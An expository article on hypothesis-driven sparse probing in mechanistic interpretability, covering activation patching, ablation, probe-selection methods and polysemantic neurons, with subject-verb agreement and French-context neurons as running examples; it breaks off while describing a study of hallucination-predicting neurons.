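# Finding the components behind a model's behaviour with hypothesis-driven sparse probing

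## What does it mean for a component to be responsible for a behaviour?

Hypothesis-driven sparse probing is a way of finding which parts of a language model carry a particular concept and checking whether the model uses them to produce a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. The researcher starts with a guess, for instance that the model computes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She trains a simple classifier that can read only a few of the model's internal parts, then alters those parts and observes the effect on the output. The name covers a family of methods that share this approach rather than a single algorithm.

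Most of the difficulty is in getting from "this part carries the concept" to "this part produces the behaviour". Subject-verb agreement shows why. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model with a decent grasp of English should prefer "are" to "is". *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of an older kind of language model, points out that a subject and its verb can be any distance apart, with nouns of a different grammatical number between them. Here the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb, so a model that went by the nearest noun would wrongly choose "is".

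### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer $l$ as

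$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \text{Attention}(x^{l})\big).$$

The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a mixture of information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream and writes back a fixed vector scaled by that number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to name.

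In the example, the model has to predict the verb at the position of "cabinet". In this layout, information about "keys" can reach that position only through attention, so at least one head must take part. We don't yet know which head, or what the neurons do with the information once it arrives.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 3, the model gives "are" about twenty times the probability of "is".

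A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP layer.

### Readable, necessary, sufficient

Subject number is readable from an attention head if a probe, a simple classifier trained on the head's output, distinguishes plural subjects from singular ones nearly every time. The head is necessary for the behaviour if disabling it makes the model lose its preference for "are" after a plural subject. A set of components is sufficient if the model still prefers "are" when only that set carries the right information about the subject.

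People often confuse these claims, and readability is by far the easiest to establish. The vectors for "key" and "keys" already differ before the first layer runs, and the residual stream carries that difference forward. Many later components will therefore hold some trace of it, whether or not anything after them uses it.

A recent experiment illustrates how wide the gap can be between what an attention head tracks and how much it affects behaviour. Earlier work had identified four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend only to a different noun. Given "The flower by the bed is", they tested whether the model preferred a word that suits flowers ("blooming") or one that suits beds ("made"). They scored the preference on a scale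 where 1 means the model behaves as though the flower were the only noun in the sentence, and 0 as though the bed were. Redirecting the heads lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons, so this measure did not clearly distinguish the syntax heads from random ones. A second measure, which covered all possible next words, did distinguish them, since random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of comparisons.

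The experiment used only 48 sentences and measured the word after the verb, not the choice of "is" or "are". Attention from a verb to its subject comes one position too late to help choose that verb, so the experiment doesn't show that the four heads are useless for agreement. But their attention patterns alone would not have justified calling them the mechanism behind GPT-2's grasp of subjects. Timkey and Linzen suggest redundancy as one explanation, since other components may carry the same information.

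### Ablation and patching

To test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, researchers ablate it, replacing its activation with something uninformative, and check whether the behaviour degrades. The choice of replacement matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, and later layers may depend on a constant offset that the component normally supplies. Mean ablation keeps that offset by substituting the component's average activation over many prompts. However, the average can still be a value the component never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou et al., 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean falls in the empty middle. Resample ablation avoids this problem by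 substituting the component's activation on another real prompt.

The other prompt can be closely matched to the original. If the original is "The keys to the cabinet", the other prompt could be "The key to the cabinet", which differs in little besides the number of the subject. This is the corrupted input, which resembles the original but lacks the feature that triggers the behaviour. If we replace a head's output on the original with its output on the corrupted input and the model switches from "are" to "is", the head was passing on something about number. Zero ablation of the same head could do the same damage for a different reason, such as removing a signal that a verb is due.

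Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another in this way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls its two directions noising and denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. To denoise in the example here, the researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", inserts one head's activation from the "keys" run, and checks whether the model now predicts "are".

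Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose two heads each carry the information that the subject is plural, and either one is enough for the model to produce "are". Noising one head has no effect because the other still carries the information, but denoising either one restores "are". Now suppose one head carries the information that there is a plural noun, another that this noun is the subject, and a neuron depends on both. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss real components in one of these cases.

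Redundancy of the first kind occurs in practice. Some heads contribute little until a researcher disables another head, and then make up for much of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation was about 70% of the original effect. Disabling the head then has only about 30% of the effect it would have without compensation, though that is usually still detectable.

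Denoising can also mislead, because a component in a late layer has already received what the earlier layers computed on the clean prompt. Restoring it can therefore bring back "are" even if it only passes on a result that other components computed.

How the input is corrupted also affects the result. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of swapping the words. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and found that noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did. They recommend swaps because noise may push the model into states that never occur with ordinary text.

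*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) used denoising patching to give a fairly detailed account of subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Patching head 7 in layer 13 did more to restore the correct verb than patching any other head. The head's output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP responds to that direction, promoting plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular ones when it is negative. Adding the direction found on English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences flipped the predicted verb from singular to plural. This is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets, because the edit changed the verb as predicted and left the other top predictions mostly unchanged.

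A head that writes a signal and a neuron that reads it are the start of a circuit. In a graph of the model, with components as nodes and information flow as edges, a circuit is a subgraph that is thought to carry out a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) add the practical condition that a circuit should be sparse and recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They also found that quite different subgraphs of the same model can meet this condition, for agreement and other tasks, so it is safer to say "a circuit" than "the circuit".

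Testing whether a whole circuit is sufficient means ablating everything outside it. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025), a small single-author study, did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. With 12 of the 144 heads left intact, the model picked the right verb form 65% of the time, against 70% for the full model. However, every subject in this test was singular, so heads that simply favoured "walks" over "walk" would also pass. On plural subjects ("Alice and Bob"), an enlarged set of 23 heads scored 53%, close to guessing between two options, while the full model scored 88%. Africa distrusts the poor scores because his search added heads one at a time and may have missed combinations that work only together.

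### How to score an intervention

Interventions rarely flip an output cleanly, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual one for a choice between two words is the logit difference,

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}).$$

For denoising, Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

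In a made-up example, the difference is 3 on "The keys to the cabinet" and −2 on "The key to the cabinet". If patching a head into the second run raises the difference to 1, the head recovers 3/5 of the gap, or 60%. The measure can register a contribution even when the verb doesn't flip, which is an advantage over accuracy when many components each contribute a little. It also ignores components that raise "are" and "is" equally.

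Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) show the benefit of that last property in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They patched attention heads in multilingual models across 29 languages. Among languages that conjugate their verbs, the maps of important heads were more similar when the score was the contrast between two verb forms than when it was the logit of the correct form alone. The logit alone apparently also picks out many heads that help predict the word but have little to do with inflection.

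However, the logit difference can mislead. If a patch damages the corrupted run until the model has no preference between the verbs, the difference in the example moves from −2 to 0, which scores as 40% recovery even though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately.

The main alternative is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's entire next-token distribution before and after the intervention:

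$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_{w} P_{\text{clean}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(w)}{P(w)}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows with any departure, including changes in the probability of "were" or "have", which the logit difference does not measure. This makes it useful when some components push against the right answer, as head 7 in layer 17 of Gemma 2B does. A circuit that leaves out such a head can show a larger logit difference than the full model, and so appear to outperform it. KL divergence counts this mismatch as an error, but it also counts changes unrelated to agreement.

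### The working loop

Hypothesis-driven work follows a fixed order. The researcher first states a hypothesis, for example, that the model computes whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose the verb. She collects sentences and labels each subject singular or plural, varying the number of the other nouns independently. Otherwise, in a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet", the probe may learn to track "cabinet" instead of "keys". She then fits a sparse probe, a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero weights, so it can use at most $k$ components. She intervenes on the components the probe selected and, for comparison, on randomly chosen ones. Finally, she revises the hypothesis based on the results and repeats the process.

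Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, went through nearly this whole loop, though their probes were not sparse. They studied how BERT, an older Google transformer that fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides, chooses between "is" and "are". They guessed that BERT stores subject number along a few directions in its vectors of 768 numbers. They trained a linear probe on vectors from the subject's position, erased the direction it had used, and trained another, repeating this until they had eight directions. Then they moved each vector to the opposite side along those directions. When they made this edit at layer 8, at every position in the sentence, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. Erasing subject number would have left BERT near 50%,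 so the edit had reversed the information rather than just removing it.

The same edit had no effect in layers 10 to 12, so Hao and Linzen revised their hypothesis. They suspected that the information about subject number had moved to the position of the verb. They trained new probes there, and accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. A failed intervention alone doesn't show whether the concept plays no part or the researcher looked in the wrong place.

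Their probes could use all 768 numbers at once. A sparse probe is limited to a few, so fitting it produces a short list of components to test. This assumes that the concept sits in few places. The assumption held in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020), which traced the influence of the subject on the verb through 650 neurons of a recurrent network and found it concentrated in two, the same two that an earlier ablation study had singled out. It may not hold everywhere, or for every kind of sentence. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) found two distinct mechanisms for agreement depending on sentence structure, so neurons selected on one sentence type may be the wrong ones for another.

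In automatic circuit search, the researcher supplies a task (prompts with a clean and a corrupted version) and a metric such as KL divergence, and an algorithm removes the parts of the model that barely affect the metric. The best-known example is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher doesn't have to specify a feature such as subject number, so the search can find components that nobody thought to look for. But it returns a subgraph without labels, and someone still has to work out what each part computes. A sparse probe tests for a feature the researcher has already named, so its results come labelled, but it can't find features the researcher didn't think to test for.

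## How does a hypothesis become a sparse probe?

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for the fitting step of this loop. They probed seven Pythia models for over 100 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. Pythia is a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, and the seven ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

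Their probes read MLP neurons, one layer at a time, rather than the residual stream. Each neuron passes through the layer's nonlinear function on its own, so a single neuron may represent a concept. Rotating every vector in the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would give essentially the same model, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with a few of the stream's entries. As a check, they looked for 21 two-word phrases in early layers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The best single neurons identified the phrases better than the best random mixtures of neurons did.

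For each token $i$, the researcher records the activations $a_i$ of all the neurons in a layer and sets a label $y_i$ to 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. A k-sparse probe is the solution to

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top a_i+b)}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_0\le k.$$

The sum is the logistic loss, which is small when the probe is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The expression $\|w\|_0$ counts the non-zero weights. The concept appears only in the labels.

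### Choosing the examples

Suppose the hypothesis is that the model has a neuron for politicians. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, a neuron that fires on all political content will score as well as a true politician neuron, because the dataset has no examples like "The Democratic Party" to distinguish them. If the negative examples are random tokens instead, a neuron that fires on any person's name will score well, because few random tokens name anyone. To rule out both alternatives, the researcher needs negative examples that include names of non-politicians and political text that doesn't name anybody.

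Gurnee and colleagues designed several of their datasets to guard against likely confusions of this sort. For a phrase such as "social security", they took 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in "social" plus some other word, and 4,000 ending in another word plus "security", so a neuron that detects only one of the two words scores badly. For denominators in mathematical text, half the negative examples were numerators and half were random tokens. For facts about people, the probes used activations only at the surname, since first names reveal gender. No name appeared more than three times.

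Some concepts, like being in French, apply to a whole passage. The researcher can average each neuron's activation over the passage and train the probe on the averages, but this loses information about where the neuron fired. For example, if a quarter of the words in a French passage are nouns, a neuron with activation 1 on every word has the same average as a neuron with activation 4 on the nouns and 0 elsewhere. The averages don't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so the researcher has to check the activations on individual tokens afterwards. Taking the maximum instead has the same problem, because a single strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough to produce a high value.

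Averaging doesn't remove confounds either. The text in French and the other languages came from European Parliament proceedings, which keeps the topics similar across languages, but Gurnee and colleagues still worried that their probes might pick up some feature of style or topic. For source code, they skipped the first 50 tokens of each file, which are often a licence notice in plain English.

### Precision and recall

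With $k=1$, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. In a made-up dataset of 1,000 tokens, 100 belong to politicians' names. Neuron A exceeds its threshold, or "fires", on 95 of the 100 and on 5 of the other 900. Neuron B fires on all 100 and on 300 of the others.

Precision is the share of a neuron's firings that fall on positive examples. Recall is the share of positive examples on which it fires. The F1 score combines them:

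$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

| Neuron | True positives | False positives | Missed positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Plain accuracy would be a poor metric here because a probe that never predicts "politician" is right 90% of the time, while B identifies every politician but is right only 70% of the time.

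Neuron A looks like a close match to the concept. Neuron B fires on every politician, but three quarters of its firings are on something else. Precision and recall are the same whatever those 300 other tokens are, so the natural next step is to read them. If they are parties, elections and parliaments, B probably tracks politics in general, and the hypothesis was too narrow. If they are a mix of recipes, place names and chemistry, B is polysemantic, meaning that it fires on several unrelated concepts.

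Suppose neuron C fires on 40 of the politicians and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.57. This suggests that C responds to a narrower concept than "politician", perhaps "head of government".

Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns in the largest Pythia model. One neuron had high recall but low precision for passive verbs, because it fired on every passive verb in their data but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles that modify nouns. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches an ordinary grammatical category, and I doubt anyone would have guessed either pattern in advance.

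Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the dataset. A fires on 5 of 900 negatives, or 0.56%. On ordinary text where one token in a thousand belongs to a politician's name, the same rate would produce 555 false positives for every 95 true ones, and precision would fall from 0.95 to about 0.15. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with a similar problem while probing for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95, but when they counted all its activations, less than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they had almost no effect on the score.

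### Choosing k neurons

Suppose another neuron, A′, fires on exactly the same tokens as A. Ranking neurons one at a time would select A and A′ as the best two, but together they do no better than either alone, because they make the same ten mistakes. If B doesn't fire on any of A's five false positives, a probe that requires both A and B to fire has 95 true positives and no false positives. Its F1 is 0.97, so the best pair includes B, even though B scored worst alone.

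To be sure of finding the best set of neurons, one would have to consider a very large number of combinations. Each layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which makes about 134 million pairs and roughly $10^{19}$ sets of five. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of neurons grows. In practice, researchers use shortcuts to choose the neurons, then refit an ordinary logistic regression on them.

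The simplest shortcut scores each neuron by the difference between its average activation on positive and negative examples:

$$s_j=\left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}a_{ij}-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}a_{ij}\right|,$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative examples. The absolute value matters because a neuron that goes quiet when the concept appears is informative too. This takes a fraction of a second, but it scores each neuron alone and would pick A and A′.

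Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect relationships that a difference in means misses, such as when a neuron has moderate activations on positives and either very high or very low ones on negatives. However, a linear probe can't make much use of such a neuron by itself, because no single threshold separates the classes. Mutual information also scores neurons one at a time.

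With L1 regularisation, the researcher evaluates all the neurons together by training one probe on the whole layer with a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$ added to the loss. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the researcher keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest remaining weights. It also shrinks the weights that survive, which biases them, as *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) points out. Refitting the probe on the selected neurons without the penalty corrects the weights but doesn't change which neurons were selected. In *Sparse Classification*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) found that on synthetic data the L1 method kept selecting irrelevant features however many examples they gave it.

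Bertsimas and his co-authors proposed an exact alternative, which Gurnee and colleagues adapted as "optimal sparse probing". Let $s$ be a list of zeros and ones recording which neurons are in the set, and let $c(s)$ be the lowest loss that a classifier can reach with that set. With a penalty on the squared weights (L2 regularisation) added to the loss, $c$ is a convex function, so a flat plane that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. The algorithm exploits this as follows:

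1. Start with some set $s_1$, such as the one L1 regularisation selects, and fit a classifier to it. This gives the loss $c(s_1)$ and its slope, which estimates how much each other neuron would help.
2. Use these to draw a plane below the loss: $c(s)\ge c(s_1)+\nabla c(s_1)^\top(s-s_1)$ for every set $s$.
3. Find the set of at most $k$ neurons for which the planes drawn so far allow the lowest loss.
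4. Fit a classifier to that set and add its plane. Repeat until the actual loss is no higher than the planes allow, at which point no other set can beat it.

Each plane, or "cut", rules out many sets, so no one has to try them. In a test on 1,145 lung cancer patients with data on 14,858 genes, about as many as the neurons in a layer of the largest Pythia, this method distinguished two types of tumour using 50 genes. The L1 method used 171 genes and did very slightly better.

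In sparse probing, the exact search guarantees less than its name suggests. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues ran it on only the 50 neurons per layer with the largest difference in means, and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached for larger $k$. The search also used the hinge loss, which is related to the logistic loss, and often needed strong L2 regularisation to finish quickly. So even a completed search proves only that a set is the best choice from those 50 neurons for that loss and penalty.

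Their comparison of the methods gives average F1 on held-out examples, using the best layer for each concept and model:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
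| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The serious methods for choosing neurons never differ by more than 0.02 in F1. The one that needs the least compute does about as well as any when choosing a single neuron, but methods that consider neurons jointly do slightly better as $k$ grows. Eight random neurons reach an F1 of 0.755, so a probe that scores 0.8 at $k=8$ is only a small improvement on random selection.

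These scores are comparable because the final classifier was the same kind each time. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) mixed classifiers and neuron rankings from different methods, using word vectors from a multilingual version of BERT. A classifier with a random or even reversed ranking sometimes beat a different classifier that had its own best ranking. A high score at a given $k$ may therefore come from a good classifier rather than well-chosen neurons. Ranking by difference of means didn't give the best predictions in their tests. But changing the neurons it picked affected the model's output more than changing those picked by the two probe-based rankings, which is another reason not to choose a method by F1 alone.

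The other method Gurnee and colleagues propose, adaptive thresholding, suits a researcher who wants results for many values of $k$. She fits a probe to a large set of neurons, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, refits the probe on those, and repeats until few remain. In their experiments on model size, Gurnee and colleagues lowered $k$ from 256 to 1.

Refitting at each step matters when neurons carry overlapping information. Suppose a probe uses neurons A, A′ and B, where A′ duplicates A. The probe splits the weight between the duplicates, giving each 0.5, and gives B 0.6. Cutting straight to one neuron would keep B. Cutting first to two keeps B and one of the duplicates, say A. After refitting, A's weight rises to about 1, so the next cut correctly removes B. The procedure can still go wrong, because a neuron it drops early can't return.

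Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, used a one-step version on an image classifier. Halfway through training a probe, they set all but the $k$ largest weights to zero, kept them there, and trained the remaining weights further. This is quicker, but cutting only once risks the mistake in the example above.

### Redundant neurons and repeated fitting

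A 1-sparse probe returns either A or A′, and its score doesn't show that the other exists. Allowing a second neuron doesn't reveal it either, because the best pair is A and B. Ablating A alone may then have no effect, as with redundant attention heads.

The choice between A and A′ is arbitrary, and L1 regularisation doesn't settle it. If the signal they share requires a total weight of 1, the L1 penalty is the same whether A has all the weight or each has half. Splitting the weight evenly halves the L2 penalty, so L2 regularisation favours keeping both, but it doesn't produce a short list.

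Real neurons overlap in this way. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used L1 probes to look for neurons that predict false answers in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Across three sets of questions, the probes selected 22 of the model's roughly 348,000 MLP neurons. Of those, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probes on resampled data, the overlap between two selections (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the questions. A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variance unshared, so many of these neurons are only partly redundant. But the selection changes so much with the sample that it is hard to defend as the definitive set of hallucination neurons.

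One remedy is to remove the selected neurons from the pool and fit the probe again, repeating until the score drops to that of random neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call this iterative pruning and recommend it for listing all the important neurons. Hao and Linzen did much the same with directions in BERT, erasing one and training a new probe to find the next. In the made-up example, once A is removed, the next probe selects A′. The two may be duplicates only on these 1,000 tokens. If A′ also fires on monarchs and the dataset has none, only a wider set of examples will distinguish them.

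Removing a neuron from the probe's inputs doesn't change the model, so it can't reveal a backup neuron that stays inactive while the main one works. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, therefore changes the model between rounds. It fixes the neurons found so far at an average value, reruns the model, and fits new probes to the new activations, for up to three rounds. This takes more compute than refitting on stored activations, but it may reveal backups that switch on only after the main neurons are fixed.

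"Iterative" sparse probing can therefore refer to three quite different procedures:

| What the researcher changes | What she keeps | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The number of neurons, $k$ | The labels and the starting pool of neurons | Which few neurons best predict these labels |
| The pool, by removing neurons already found | The labels | Whether other neurons carry the same information |
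| The labels or the negative examples | The model | Whether the original concept was too broad, too narrow or confused with another |

Only the last of these revises the hypothesis. For the paper-title neuron, the researcher would relabel section headings as positive, or probe for titles and headings separately. She should test the revised hypothesis on fresh text, because she chose it to fit the old text.

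### Concepts that need several neurons

Sometimes no single neuron predicts the feature well, but a few together do. One possible reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Features then have to share neurons, which makes at least some of the neurons polysemantic.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one early layer that fire on "social security" but mostly not on either word alone. Each also fires on many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly. But the unrelated inputs differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations is high on "social security" and lower on nearly everything else. Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the model never has to represent two at once.

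Polysemantic neurons can look specialised. The phrase dataset contained no unrelated text, so a neuron that fired on "social security" and many other things could still get a nearly perfect score. The strongest activations can also mislead. For one neuron in the smallest Pythia, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe", even though the neuron fires on a wide variety of text.

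Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They probed for 1,500 two-word phrases and got a mean AUC of 0.988, meaning a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 98.8% of the time. Yet the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases. This is a harsh test, since a neuron that helps represent a phrase in superposition may fire more strongly on something else, but it does show that an excellent probe score is not evidence of a dedicated neuron.

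Because of such results, many researchers prefer to probe the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few learned features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) takes this approach. It isn't settled, however, that these features are better to probe than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those features.

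A concept may need several neurons for reasons other than superposition. It may be a union of narrower concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" needs several of them. On closer inspection, though, most of these neurons represented a sport in general, and the ice hockey one seemed to represent Canada. The concept may also be a composition, which requires all of its features to be present. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. Each neuron has low precision on its own, but the three together pick out the right people.

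Checking which neurons fire together distinguishes a union from a composition or superposition. In a union, usually only one of the neurons fires on each positive example, such as the baseball neuron on a baseball player. In a composition or in superposition, all of them fire on each positive example. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to look at what else each neuron fires on. In a composition, the female neuron should also fire on women who have nothing to do with soccer, while a neuron in superposition should fire on things with no common theme. This test isn't decisive, because a neuron for one part of a composition can itself be polysemantic.

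The change in F1 as $k$ grows is another clue. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which works with sparse autoencoder features, takes a rise of more than 0.03 from one additional feature as a sign that a concept has split into narrower ones. That threshold wouldn't work well for neurons. In the comparison of selection methods above, going from one neuron to two raised the average F1 by 0.02 to 0.035, so a typical concept would be close to the threshold.

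Sparse probes work poorly for some concepts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron using true and false factual statements. Small probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the large probe was detecting the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. Testing only a dense probe would have shown the 90% accuracy without giving any reason to doubt what the probe detected.

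## Do the neurons a sparse probe finds cause the behaviour?

Probing leaves the model unchanged, so even a perfect score can't show that a neuron affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ablated some of the neurons they had found. Their clearest cases were context neurons, which respond to a property of a whole passage, such as being French text or Go code.

They had a reason to expect single neurons to represent such properties. Unlike a two-word phrase, the language of a passage matters at almost every token and can coincide with many other properties. Confusing it with something else would hurt the model's predictions, so the model may dedicate a neuron to it.

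The context neurons were mostly in the middle layers. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, one neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, which suggests it helps the model distinguish uses of the same word. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation on every token, so they could rule out a neuron that fires only on French nouns. The labels are still approximate, since many code neurons stop firing inside comments and the French neuron fires on French names in text that isn't French.

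The phrase neurons in the early layers are harder to test by ablation because they are polysemantic. One neuron in the smallest Pythia responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Ablating it could damage predictions after either phrase and many others, so worse predictions wouldn't show what the neuron is for. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this problem is concentrated in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers. Neurons there tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, the pattern the researchers expected from superposition.

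### Ablating the French neuron

A model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, setting the French neuron to zero on every token raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, setting one French neuron to zero raised it by 0.2%. Loss on other kinds of text hardly changed.

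If the loss on French text was originally 3 in both models, an 8% rise would take it to 3.24 and lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 21%. A 0.2% rise would lower that probability by about 0.6%.

The 8% figure is good evidence that the smallest model relies on this neuron when it processes French. The fact that the damage is confined to French is weaker evidence, because the neuron barely activates on other text, so setting it to zero there changes almost nothing. Zeroing any neuron that fired only on French would leave other text unaffected, whether or not the model made much use of that neuron.

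The loss also covers everything about predicting French, including spelling, grammar and vocabulary, so turning off a neuron that only helped with accented letters would raise it too. The model may also never have encountered a French passage with the French neuron off, so some of the increase in loss could come from conflicting signals rather than missing information.

The small effect in the largest model has at least two possible explanations. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the job may be split among several narrower neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this kind of splitting happens to some concepts as models grow. A large model might have separate neurons for different kinds of word in capitals, such as abbreviations and Python constants, where a small model has just one. Ablating several French neurons together would show how much the model depends on the group,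 but not which explanation is right.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

French is a property of the input. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead probed for a model behaviour, giving false answers, and then intervened on the neurons they found. They studied six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. Using another model, GPT-4o, they located the words that contained the answer, since a false answer can be surrounded by harmless words such as "The answer is". For each neuron they computed its share of the MLP's output,

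$$c_j=\frac{\|a_j w_j\|}{\left\|\sum_m a_m w_m\right\|},$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ the vector it writes to the residual stream. They averaged this over the answer words and trained an L1-regularised probe to recognise false answers. The negative examples included correct answers and the words around both kinds of answer, so a neuron that fires on every answer would not do well. The neurons with positive weights are their "H-Neurons".

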